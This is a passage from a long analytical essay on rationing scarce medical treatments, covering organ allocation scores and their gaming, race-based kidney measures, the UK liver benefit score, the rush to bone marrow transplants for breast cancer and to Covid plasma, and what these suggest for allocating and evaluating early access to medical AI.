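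OPTN has reduced the advantage without banning the practice. For kidneys, it replaced the fixed local areas of the 1980s with a circle of 250 miles around the donor's hospital, so a patient's address matters less. Some of the advantage remains. Other minutes from OPTN (2025) record a complaint that liver patients on two lists can receive a different exception score at each hospital, although their risk of dying is the same.

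Doctors can also change how sick a patient looks. Under the liver rules of the 1990s, patients in intensive care got priority. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle allegations that its Chicago hospital had put liver patients in intensive care to move them up the list. MELD made manipulation harder because the score doesn't depend on whether a patient is in intensive care, but staff could still misreport treatment that affects it. The original MELD rules set creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who had dialysis twice in a week, which would raise the score of the patient described above from 21 to 30. German investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that staff at some hospitals had reported dialysis that never took place.

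In October 2018, OPTN replaced three levels of priority for heart transplants with six and tied many of them to the patient's treatment. Patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device threaded into the main artery, were placed in the second-highest level, while stable patients with a permanent pump were usually placed in the fourth. The rules had a subtler effect that required no false records, as the share of heart recipients who had been on a balloon pump rose from less than a tenth before the change to more than a quarter soon afterwards.

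Patients' hearts can't have started failing so differently within a year or two, so the rules must have changed what doctors did. Some of that may have been good medicine, because a doctor who expects a heart within two weeks can reasonably choose a temporary pump over major surgery to implant a permanent one. But balloon pumps can cause bleeding and infection, and usually keep the patient in intensive care. A doctor who waits until one is strictly necessary also puts their own patient behind those of less scrupulous colleagues. In 2023 OPTN approved a tighter rule that generally requires hospitals to show that drugs have failed before a balloon pump qualifies a patient for the higher priority.

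### Race in the kidney measure

Some of the worst errors came from the measure itself, not from gaming. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, and for years the common equations also raised the result for Black patients, one of them by about 16%. With that equation, a blood test that gave a white patient a score of 18 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex nearly 21, so only the white patient could start accumulating waiting time.

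OPTN banned these equations on 27 July 2022. The ban didn't restore the waiting time that some patients had already lost, so from January 2023 hospitals had to identify those patients. According to SRTR (2024), the national transplant registry, patients qualified if their kidney function was above 20 with the racial adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it. Hospitals had a year to review their lists, and OPTN then backdated the waiting time of each patient who qualified.

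By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years of waiting time each. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports a study in which the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no clear change among other candidates. Rates then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month in both groups, so the cause is probably something that affected both, although ConsultantLive took the decline among Black candidates as a sign that the gains were stalling.

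The repair worked only where the old results survived. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received time | 109 |
| Lacked the laboratory records | 104 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

Almost as many patients missed out for lack of paperwork as received waiting time. The 274 did not include people who were never referred because of the old equation.

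### The British liver score

Since 2018 the UK has offered about half its donated livers through a national scheme that mostly ranks patients by how much they would gain from a transplant. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered putting the sickest first (need), favoring those likely to live longest with the new liver (utility), or favoring those who would gain the most extra life (benefit). It chose benefit, which it measures with the Transplant Benefit Score. The score uses 28 facts about the donor and patient to predict survival with and without the transplant, then subtracts the second from the first.

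The predictions stop at five years, because the developers had good data for that long and no longer. Researchers in Edinburgh modelled what this did to two age groups with liver disease of similar severity. The median predictions were:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with one | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

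The score counts at most five years of survival after a transplant, although a younger patient might live another 40 with a new liver. Younger patients' better chance of surviving without a transplant still counts against them. The cap also makes patients' survival after the operation look similar. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need. They argue that checks for bias should start with what an algorithm predicts, whereas public discussion of this one had focused on its 28 inputs.

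A patient group had pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reports that in 2023 younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. One liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, answered that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures show that the specialist exaggerated, but not that the ranking treated younger patients fairly.

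The score also predicted that patients with liver cancer would outlive otherwise identical patients without it. The developers had built separate models for the two groups, and researchers noticed the mistake only when they ran the same imaginary patient through both. Cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score in its first three years. An update in October 2022 was meant to correct this.

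There is also evidence in favour of the score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not suffer. The later record looks weaker. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, and the figure has ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. It is hard to say how much of either result came from the score, because the scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one and later operated during a pandemic.

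The software has also been difficult to maintain. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which patients appeared in the liver ranking, and the error lasted eight days. More seriously, some agreed corrections to the liver scheme had waited over five years, according to *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease.

That response welcomed the draft findings of an official review in September 2025. The review proposed to base the score on need, to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, and to let patients calculate their own priority and appeal against it. It also proposed to count quality of life, which patient groups had asked for in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Some of their members had been too ill to work for years while their scores implied they were fairly safe. By December the review was complete, and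 *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) announced that Ian Rowe, who had co-written several of the critiques, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.

### Organs that skip the list

A good ranking helps only if people follow it. American procurement organisations sometimes offer an organ to a hospital further down the match run, the ranked list of candidates for that organ. They usually say that the organ would spoil while dozens of surgeons with higher-ranked patients declined it. Officials call this allocation out of sequence.

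| Period | Transplants out of sequence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2% of kidneys from deceased donors (342) |
| 2023 | 16% of kidneys from deceased donors (2,927) |
| 2024 | 19% of all organs from deceased donors |
| June 2025 | 15.2% of allocations |

The kidney figures come from a study summarised in Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), and the later figures come from *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. The GAO counted 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, and 19% of that is about 7,800 organs.

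The proportion of kidneys that hospitals discarded rose by 6.8% over the same three years, although it should have fallen if skipping patients on the list rescued kidneys that would otherwise spoil. Donors were also getting older and sicker, however, so the proportion might have risen further without skipping. The study also found socioeconomic disparities in who benefited. A procurement worker in a hurry will naturally call a surgeon who usually says yes, and that surgeon's patients are not a random sample of the list.

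The federal government ordered a correction in February 2025, and OPTN sent it a plan in March (OPTN, 2025). One difficulty was that nobody had agreed which skips to count. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, calls them "permissible deviations", but The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) gives a working definition from August 2025 that covers only departures that OPTN policy does not allow. Also in August, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency in charge, opened a public dashboard of skipped patients.

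*Organ transplant system sees reforms and new safeguards* reports that the rate had fallen by more than half by early 2026, and that there were 116 fewer kidney transplants from deceased donors in 2025 than in 2024. That drop is less than 1%, so the crackdown doesn't seem to have wasted kidneys on a large scale, though one year's total is a crude test. Some patient groups didn't want more rules. In a letter that the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) published in February, they said that the problem had "largely resolved itself" for lungs, and that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of OPTN's own lung committee.

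### Is it fair to go first because you came first?

All these scores have needed correction, which makes a simple queue look attractive. Anyone can understand a queue and check that nobody has pushed in. Doctors don't have to compare the value of two lives, and patients can estimate how long they will wait. The ethicist James Childress argued in 1970 that a queue works as a kind of natural lottery, since nobody chooses when to fall ill.

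Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel rejected queues in a 2009 paper on scarce treatments, arguing that they favor people who are rich, well informed and well connected, because such people reach the front sooner. The American kidney list supports their argument, since patients joined it at very different stages of the same disease depending on their clinic, their insurance and, until 2022, their race. These objections concern when waiting time starts, and counting it from the first dialysis session partly addressed them. But changing the start date doesn't make a queue account for urgency. If one patient will die this week and another can safely wait a year, treating the second one first because they applied earlier is indefensible.

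Queues therefore work best where a month's delay harms everyone about equally and waiting time is counted from the same stage of illness. Kidney patients on dialysis come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but liver patients don't. The British Liver Trust says that waiting time usually plays no part in the UK liver score because research shows it doesn't serve need, utility or benefit. The UK does use a queue for a small group whose liver problems the survival models handle badly, such as people with unbearable itching. The computer allocates a random 10% of the livers in the main pool to that group, where patients are prioritised by waiting time. This is a reserved share, like those some hospitals used for Covid drugs, and it is a sensible way to treat people whose need nobody can score.

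### Queues and scores for medical AI

A sign-up queue for medical AI would be worse than the kidney list, because a person's waiting time would start when they heard about the product. Suppose the developer has 1,000 places for 3,000 ordinary applicants and 1,000 who live far from any specialist. If the ordinary applicants hear on Monday and the remote ones on Friday, the places will be gone before any remote patient applies. A plain lottery would give the remote patients about 250 places.

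The developer could keep applications open for a month and ignore the order in which they arrive. It could also adopt the fix used for kidney waiting lists and count waiting time from a date in the medical record, such as the first visit about the unexplained illness. Patients who rarely see a doctor would still start late, but not as late as they would if joining the list depended on reading technology news. A single list shared by all participating hospitals would stop people from applying at several of them.

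Scoring applicants by need encourages the kind of gaming seen with heart transplants. If the developer gave priority to patients who had seen many specialists without getting a diagnosis, or who had been in hospital, doctors could order another referral or admission, at some cost and risk to the patient, and use a chatbot to help write the application. Recorded weight loss or blood results would be harder to manufacture. But an undiagnosed illness has no equivalent of MELD, because the three MELD tests work only for patients already known to have failing livers. The developer would probably be more honest if it used a few broad levels of need, with random checks of the records behind them, instead of a precise score. Hiding the formula would make gaming harder, but liver patients in Britain had good reason to resent a score they couldn't calculate or challenge.

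Nobody can calculate a benefit score for a system that has no record of outcomes. The British developers had a national registry of transplant patients and still had to limit their predictions to five years. A company with a new diagnostic model has no such registry, and a new version may make the data it does collect out of date. The company would be tempted to predict something it can measure soon, such as whether a test confirms the diagnosis within a month. That would favor patients with infections over those with slow diseases that take a year to confirm, much as the five-year cap favored older patients over younger ones. A developer that uses any score should also keep the original data behind each decision. If a measure proves biased, the developer will need that data to recalculate the ranking, and it was missing for the 104 kidney patients without laboratory records.

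Access to AI has a large advantage over organs because a place can often be shared or passed on. A surgeon can't take back a kidney that went to the wrong person. If each patient needs a diagnostic system for about two weeks, 1,000 places can serve all 4,000 applicants in eight weeks, and the ranking decides only how long each person waits, from no time to six weeks. The developer can also give an unused place to somebody else the same day.

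Passing places on from one patient to the next works well when the limit is the number of patients that clinicians can supervise at once. If the developer has instead capped the total number of people exposed to a system whose harms are unknown, each new patient counts towards the cap, so only 1,000 patients can have access, however quickly each of them finishes.

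## Two treatments that spread before the trials were done

A cap on early access works only if somebody has the power to set it. In the US in the 1990s, nobody had that power over bone marrow transplants for breast cancer, and tens of thousands of women had the procedure before randomised trials showed little or no gain in survival. In 2020 the government did control access to blood plasma from people who had recovered from Covid-19, but it let doctors give the plasma to about 100,000 patients without a comparison group. Doctors had reasons to believe in both treatments, but those reasons were weaker than they looked. A developer that relies on feedback from the first users of a medical AI could easily make the same mistakes.

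### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

Chemotherapy destroys bone marrow as well as tumours, and without marrow a patient can't make the blood cells that fight infection. This limited the dose doctors could safely give. By the 1980s they could give more by removing and freezing some of a woman's blood-forming cells, then returning them after chemotherapy at 2 to 10 times the usual dose. Doctors reasoned that because ordinary doses shrank tumours, much larger doses might destroy them. The treatment cost from $80,000 to over $150,000, compared with $15,000 to $40,000 for standard chemotherapy, according to *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by GAO, which conducts investigations for Congress.

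The early studies had no proper control group. Doctors gave every woman the transplant, then looked at how far her tumours shrank or compared her with earlier patients on standard treatment. *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1993 study by the oncologist William Peters, in which women who had the transplant stayed free of relapse longer than earlier patients on standard treatment.

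But the transplant patients would probably have done better than average on any treatment. Doctors seldom offered such a toxic treatment to frail women. Many also gave standard chemotherapy first and did the transplant only if the tumours shrank. In the US trial in *Conventional-dose chemotherapy compared with high-dose chemotherapy plus autologous hematopoietic stem-cell transplantation*, 553 women started on standard chemotherapy and 310 responded to it. A hospital that reported results only for women like those 310 would have left out the 44% whose cancer had not responded to chemotherapy.

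Closer examination before a transplant can create a similar illusion. Suppose extra scans find a small second tumour in a woman whose cancer doctors would once have classed as early, so they now class it as advanced. She would have been among the sickest patients in the early group but is among the healthiest in the advanced group, so moving her raises average survival in both, even though no patient lives longer.

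The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which represents many American insurers, reviewed the evidence several times and found it insufficient. Insurers refused to pay for what they considered an experiment, and patients sued. The Incidental Economist's *The rise and fall of bone marrow transplantation for breast cancer* recounts the case of Pamela Pirozzi, who won her suit in 1990. The judge thought waiting for statistical proof would leave patients "doomed to receive medical procedures that are not state of the art". In December 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to a man whose wife had died after her insurer refused to cover a transplant.

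By 1995 insurers had largely stopped refusing to pay for the treatment. GAO interviewed officials at 12 insurers, and 11 said the treatment was experimental or not yet standard. All 12 covered it anyway, and only one required patients to join a trial. Nine mentioned the threat of litigation. In September 1994 the federal government had required all its employees' health plans to cover it, partly because so many insurers already did. Eleven states eventually passed laws on coverage.

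It is easy to sympathise with the judges and juries, who saw a dying woman and a company that would save $100,000 by calling her treatment experimental. They didn't see the women who would later need to know reliably whether the treatment worked. The FDA couldn't protect those women either, because a transplant is a procedure and doesn't need marketing authorisation. AI software that doesn't count as a device is in a similar position today.

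Use grew from about 522 patients in 1989 to about 4,000 in 1994. Estimates of the total vary a good deal:

| Source | Patients treated |
|---|---|
| Mayer (2005), in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* | More than 20,000 |
| Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* | Some 30,000 |
| Mello and Brennan (2001), in *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* | More than 41,000 |

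The lowest figure is probably too low. Howard and colleagues had records of 15,847 American transplants for breast cancer between 1994 and 2005, from a registry that captured about 60% of such procedures. That implies about 26,000 transplants in those years, plus several thousand before 1994.

### Why the trials took so long

The National Cancer Institute was sponsoring three randomised trials of the transplants, which needed about 2,000 women in total. Twice that many women had a transplant in 1994 alone, but only about 5% of the breast cancer patients getting transplants were in the randomised trials. Two of the three trials recruited at half the expected speed, and a fourth trial closed because it had too few patients. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* reports that researchers expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two studies within three years, but enrolment took seven.

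Patients had little reason to join the trials. A woman who believed the transplant was her best hope could get it by asking, but in a trial she had a roughly even chance of getting standard chemotherapy instead. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a history of the episode, told Oncology NEWS International that oncologists were presenting the transplant to patients in those terms. Hospitals also made good money from transplants, and many ran small studies of their own, which competed with the large trials for patients and were unlikely to show whether the transplant worked.

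The US military's health programme did better. It paid for a transplant only if the patient enrolled in one of the three randomised trials. If every insurer had done the same, the trials could have filled within a year or two, even if most patients had refused to enrol. Such a rule puts pressure on desperate people to accept random assignment, which is a real drawback, but the treatment these women would have had an even chance of missing was unproven and dangerous. The National Institutes of Health told GAO that many insurers had once paid only within trials, but that the lawsuits, the publicity and especially the federal order for government employees had made this untenable.

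Not all patients wanted faster access. Mayer, a patient advocate, lost two friends after their transplants, one of them to damage from the treatment. She credits the National Breast Cancer Coalition with refusing to campaign for access before the trials were done, a position many people at the time considered rigid and uncaring.

### What the trials found

In spring 1999, California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* summarised five studies that researchers had just released together. Three found no significant difference, one found that transplants delayed relapse without improving survival, and one, by Werner Bezwoda in South Africa, found a large survival advantage.

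Later reviews pooled the reliable trials. *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011) analysed the records of 866 women whose breast cancer had spread to other parts of the body, from six trials. Cochrane's *High dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* counted the deaths caused by treatment in six trials of the same kind.

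| Cancer that had spread | Transplant | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 2.16 years | 2.02 years |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 11.0 months | 8.3 months |
| Deaths from treatment | 15 of 437 | 2 of 413 |

The survival gap is about seven weeks and could well be chance (p = 0.08). Berry and colleagues could not rule out a small benefit, but they found no group of patients who clearly gained. The second row helps explain why so many good doctors believed in the treatment. It held the cancer back for almost three months longer, and doctors could see that delay on a scan, but they couldn't see that the patient would die at about the same time anyway.

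For early cancer with a high risk of relapse, the evidence against transplants is stronger. Cochrane's *High-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* covers 14 trials with 5,600 women. Women who had a transplant were as likely to be alive after five years as those who didn't, but about eight times as likely to die from treatment.

Bezwoda's results were fraudulent. In 1995 he had reported a trial of 90 women in which transplants raised survival from 45 weeks to 90. For several years this was the main randomised evidence for the treatment. After his second positive trial, American auditors went to Johannesburg to examine the records. *An On-Site Audit of the South African Trial of High-Dose Chemotherapy* (Weiss, Gill and Hudis, 2001) reports that they could find files for only 61 of the 90 women. Only 25 appeared to have received their assigned treatment, and 22 of those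 had high-dose chemotherapy, so there was hardly any control group. For the second trial, of 154 women, the auditors saw the records of 58, all of whom seemed to have had the high doses (Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge, 2001, *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa*). His university dismissed him after he admitted falsifying data (CMAJ, 2000, *Cancer researcher fired after false data uncovered*).

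A doubling of survival reported in a single trial of 90 patients deserves doubt even if nobody suspects fraud. The usual check is to compare the result with other trials, but there were almost none, because the American trials couldn't find patients when the treatment was so widely available outside them. Widespread access therefore also made the fraud harder to detect.

Doctors mostly followed the results of the honest trials once they came out. Within a year of May 1999, transplants for breast cancer had fallen to less than a fifth of their peak. Hospitals in states with coverage laws dropped them about as quickly as hospitals elsewhere. The hospitals that had run the trials took longer to stop, a median of 21 months against 15 for all hospitals. Howard and colleagues suggest that some of them were still enrolling patients in other trials, and that some doctors had built careers on the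 procedure. Even so, the fast overall decline suggests that the main failure was taking years to find out whether the procedure worked.

### Convalescent plasma for Covid-19

People who recover from an infection have antibodies against it in their plasma, the liquid part of blood. Doctors have given this plasma to other patients for about a century. In early April 2020, when there was no proven drug for Covid-19, the FDA and the Mayo Clinic opened a national expanded access programme for the plasma. Doctors registered hospital patients online, and one ethics board at Mayo covered every hospital that took part. By late August more than 105,000 patients had enrolled.

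The programme's purpose was to provide access and monitor safety, so nobody was assigned to go without plasma. To look for a benefit, researchers instead compared patients by the strength of the plasma they had happened to get. *Convalescent plasma antibody levels and the risk of death from Covid-19* gives the results for 3,082 of them:

| Antibodies in the plasma | Patients | Died within 30 days |
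|---|---|---|
| High | 515 | 22.3% |
| Medium | 2,006 | 27.4% |
| Low | 561 | 29.6% |

This is better evidence than a comparison of treated and untreated patients would have been. CIDRAP's *Antibody-rich convalescent plasma may lower risk of COVID death* notes that blood centres and researchers didn't know the antibody levels at the time of transfusion, so doctors couldn't have saved the strongest plasma for the patients they thought most likely to live. But plasma varied by region and month, and so did the quality of hospital care during the first wave. And because every patient got plasma, the table can't show whether strong plasma helps or weak plasma harms.

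An earlier version of this analysis, covering 35,322 patients, appeared in August 2020, before peer review. Mayo Clinic presented it fairly modestly, as evidence that could inform future trials. The preprint also reported fewer deaths among patients who got plasma early. That finding is weaker, because patients given plasma on their second day in hospital may differ in many ways from those given it on their tenth. Physician's Weekly describes the findings as instrumental in the FDA's decision to authorise emergency use.

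The FDA announced that decision at a White House press conference on 23 August. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that of 100 people sick with Covid, plasma would have saved 35. This was badly wrong, because his figure came from a relative reduction of 35%. In the August analysis, 8.9% of patients who got strong plasma died within seven days, against 13.7% of those who got weak plasma. The first rate is 35% lower than the second, but the difference is about 5 deaths per 100 patients. The analysis also didn't show how many lives plasma saved, since it made no comparison with patients who got none. Hahn accepted the criticism the next day.

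The British RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus strong plasma. In both groups, 24% died within 28 days. The results were consistent with anything from a 7% relative fall in deaths to a 7% rise, so the trial ruled out a benefit close to the one Hahn had described.

Plasma may still work if patients get it early enough. In a later American trial, people who were ill at home received plasma with high antibody levels within about nine days of their first symptoms, and 2.9% of them needed hospital treatment, compared with 6.3% of the control group. If plasma works only when given early, the expanded access programme gave most of its plasma too late. In the August analysis, more than half the patients were already in intensive care.

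### Could the plasma programme have included a trial?

The programme's defenders make a reasonable case. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* points out that the randomised trials were still being prepared or recruiting when patients needed treatment immediately. Hospitals in New York were overwhelmed, and the programme also reached many smaller hospitals that had no research staff and would never have joined an ordinary trial. It found that fewer than 1% of patients had serious reactions to the transfusion.

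That safety finding is useful but narrow. Doctors can recognise an allergic reaction during a transfusion, but without a comparison group they can miss deaths that the treatment causes, as they did with the herpes drug IUDR.

The programme's critics reply that randomisation would have added little work. The programme already had one protocol, one ethics board and one website where doctors registered patients. The website could have randomly assigned patients to plasma or usual care, at least where there wasn't enough plasma for everyone. If only a tenth of the patients had taken part, the trial would have had about 10,500 people, nearly as many as RECOVERY. CONTAIN, a separate American trial of plasma, took 11 months to recruit 941.

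Some American doctors would have refused to register a patient who might get nothing, and a few might have filed single-patient emergency requests instead. But British doctors faced the same disease and the same lack of treatments, and thousands of their patients joined RECOVERY. Britain's chief medical officers had urged doctors to use unproven Covid treatments within trials. I think the American authorities could have made the same request, since they had more control over plasma than anyone ever had over bone marrow transplants.

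### How a useless tool can seem to save lives

The plasma comparison was at least among patients who had all received plasma. Feedback on a new AI tool often relies on a weaker comparison, between people who chose to use it and everyone else.

Suppose a tool has no effect on anyone's health, and 10% of the patients who use it early die, compared with 15% of the rest. The developer compares the two death rates and reports that the tool cuts deaths by a third. The rates are accurate, but the whole difference exists because the early users were already less likely to die before they used the tool.

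A harmful tool can pass the same test. If it raised its users' death rate from 10% to 12%, it would still seem to cut deaths by a fifth when compared with a group whose death rate was 15%.

More data would only make the false 5-point gap look more certain. The confidence interval around it would narrow from about 2 to 8 points with 900 patients in each group to about 4.7 to 5.3 points with 90,000.

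Sometimes researchers can find the cause and correct for it. Imagine that the early users simply had milder illness:

| | Early users | Deaths | Others | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 600 | 30 (5%) | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| Severe illness | 300 | 60 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| All | 900 | 90 (10%) | 900 | 135 (15%) |

Within each row of similar patients, the death rates are identical, so the apparent benefit disappears. But this comparison works only if somebody recorded how ill the patients were. Medical records are much less likely to show whether a patient has a daughter who insists on a second opinion. A random draw would balance such differences without anyone having to measure them.

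The bias can also make a treatment look worse than it is. The expanded access program for the HIV drug ddI enrolled the sickest patients, so the drug looked deadlier there than in its trials. A developer that gives early access to patients with the greatest need should expect poor raw results even from a good tool.

### How the bias gets into feedback on medical AI

With medical AI, the early results can mislead in several ways:

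- Keen clinicians volunteer first. They check the output carefully, know when to ignore it and may be better than their colleagues to begin with.
- Well-equipped hospitals can act on the answer, for instance by testing for a rare infection the same day.
- Some patients describe their symptoms much better than others. Andrew Bean's team at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios. Chatbots that saw the full text identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who had to question the chatbots themselves managed it in fewer than 35% of cases.
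- Dissatisfied users leave. If 300 of 1,000 users quit and 630 of the other 700 are happy, a survey of current users will show 90% satisfaction. Among everyone who started, it may be as low as 63%.
- Many errors never come to light. When a tool wrongly flags a scan, a biopsy soon shows the mistake. When it wrongly clears one, nobody orders the biopsy, and the cancer may surface years later at another hospital.

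Even in a randomised trial, researchers have to check a sample of the cases the tool cleared to find missed cancers, and follow up the people who stopped using it.

### Which hospitals and patients get AI first

US hospitals that belong to larger systems are much more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI, meaning models that estimate risks from patients' records. A federal survey published in 2025 found that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used it in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals and 71% of hospitals overall. The survey doesn't cover every kind of medical AI, but tools that are harder to install probably haven't spread more evenly.

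Richer hospitals also seem better at catching mistakes. Paige Nong's team at the University of Minnesota reported in 2025 that 61% of hospitals using such models had tested them for accuracy on local patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have run these tests. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that poorer hospitals have few errors just because they report few.

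In *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, Amirfar (2026), an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital that serves many poor patients, expects those patients to be among the last to benefit from medical AI. Most of Amirfar's evidence concerns older technology. Small hospitals once trailed large ones by more than 34 percentage points in adopting full electronic records. During the pandemic, Black patients, people who didn't speak English and those from poorer areas were less likely to complete video or telephone appointments. These are analogies, though the hospital survey suggests they are good ones. Direct evidence on which patients use medical AI first is scarcer.

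Freely downloadable models might narrow the gap. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (2026) argues that hospitals can run them on their own computers, keep patients' data private and avoid recurring fees, and notes that many Chinese hospitals have installed a version of DeepSeek. But the article also says these models are expensive to set up. A hospital with few IT staff may find a free model harder to use than one it pays for.

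A comparison of American hospitals with and without predictive AI is therefore largely a comparison of big systems with independent hospitals. A simple first check is to look at the years before the tool arrived. If the hospitals that later adopted it already had a death rate of 10% and the others 15%, the tool can't have caused that gap. If the gap widened after adoption, that is stronger evidence of an effect but still not conclusive, since a hospital that buys AI often hires staff or replaces its records system at about the same time.

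Early access can also leave too few participants for a comparison group, as it did with bone marrow transplants. By the survey's figures, about two-thirds of the hospitals without predictive AI in 2024 were independent, compared with about three in ten of all hospitals. A trial that needed hospitals without these tools would already have had trouble finding typical ones. The best time to randomise is before a tool has spread, because persuading a hospital to switch off a tool its doctors like is probably harder than persuading it to wait a few months for a new one.

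## Counting deaths from delay and deaths from haste

If a new treatment works, some patients who could have been saved die while researchers test it or a regulator reviews the results. Since the early 1970s, American economists and doctors have tried to count these deaths and compare them with the deaths that caution prevents. Even for a single drug, their estimates can differ more than tenfold, mainly because nobody knows what would have happened without the delay.

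### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American partner applied to the FDA in September 1960, but FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it. While the application was pending, doctors in West Germany noticed an epidemic of severe limb malformations in babies. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the toll at more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the US. The worldwide total was about 10,000.

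About 20,000 American patients still took thalidomide, because companies could then hand out unapproved drugs with little oversight. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes this as an unregulated clinical trial.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The amendments also required them to show that it worked, and gave the FDA control over experimental use. The physicians Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, argue that the law would almost certainly not have passed without thalidomide, and that its requirements would not have prevented such a disaster.

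Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, argues that the United States escaped the thalidomide disaster largely by luck. Researchers saw no sign of the birth defects in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so more laboratory work in 1961 might well have found nothing. The warning came from women in Europe who had already taken the drug. If European regulators had been as slow as the FDA, the first victims might have been American.

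This is a good argument against crediting the proof-of-effectiveness rule with stopping another thalidomide. It is a weaker argument against crediting the controls on experimental drugs, which directly addressed how those 20,000 people got the drug. The delay also protected people, whatever its reason. Gieringer estimates that approval would have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 American babies.

The US benefited from going second, which no country can do if a developer releases a medical AI everywhere on the same day. A staged rollout lets later users learn from earlier ones by design.

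### The drug lag

The FDA approved about 50 new drugs a year in the late 1950s and about 17 a year in the late 1960s. In 1974 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the drop on the 1962 law, which he estimated had cost consumers $350–450 million and gained them only $100 million.

Critics replied that the decline had begun months before the law took effect, and that other countries had seen declines too. Peltzman had a partial answer, since the number of new drugs had fallen by about half in the US relative to Britain. Critics also objected to Peltzman inferring the value of drugs from their sales. This objection is harder to answer because, as Gieringer points out, worthless patent medicines have often sold very well.

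Wardell and Lasagna compared the drugs available to doctors in Britain and the US and found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new ones, a gap that became known as the drug lag. The standard example is beta-blockers, which slow the heart. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did, but allowed companies to promote it for only a few uses. Econlib, an economics reference site, overstates the gap by dating the arrival of beta-blockers to 1967 in Europe and 1976 in the US.

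The deaths at issue were mostly among people who had survived one heart attack and might have another. In 1981 researchers published a trial in which the beta-blocker timolol prevented many such deaths. The FDA approved timolol for this purpose seven months later, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer's estimate of the cost of waiting depends on when the clock starts:

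| Start of the delay | Length | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the timolol trial, 1981 | 7 months | 4,000–5,800 |
| First clinical evidence for beta-blockers, 1974 | 7 years | 45,000–70,000 |

The larger figure assumes that doctors would have given the drugs to every suitable patient on the weaker evidence of 1974. They could already have prescribed propranolol, which was on sale for other conditions, but mostly didn't. Gieringer concedes this in a footnote, but thinks FDA labelling made doctors reluctant. Either way, the FDA was not solely responsible for the seven-year delay.

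Wardell estimated in the 1970s that another beta-blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors used practolol from 1969 to 1975, and it led to about 1,000 injury claims. Its side effects came to light only after the equivalent of 250,000 people had taken it for a year. So the lag kept a useful beta-blocker from Americans but also protected them from a harmful one. Ordinary trials probably would not have told the two apart.

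Gieringer also tried to estimate the total deaths from delay across all drugs. He estimated how far new medicines had reduced American death rates between 1950 and 1977, then assumed that each month of delay postponed those gains by a month. On that assumption, approval times of 8 to 19 months would cause between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He estimated that the FDA's caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries a decade.

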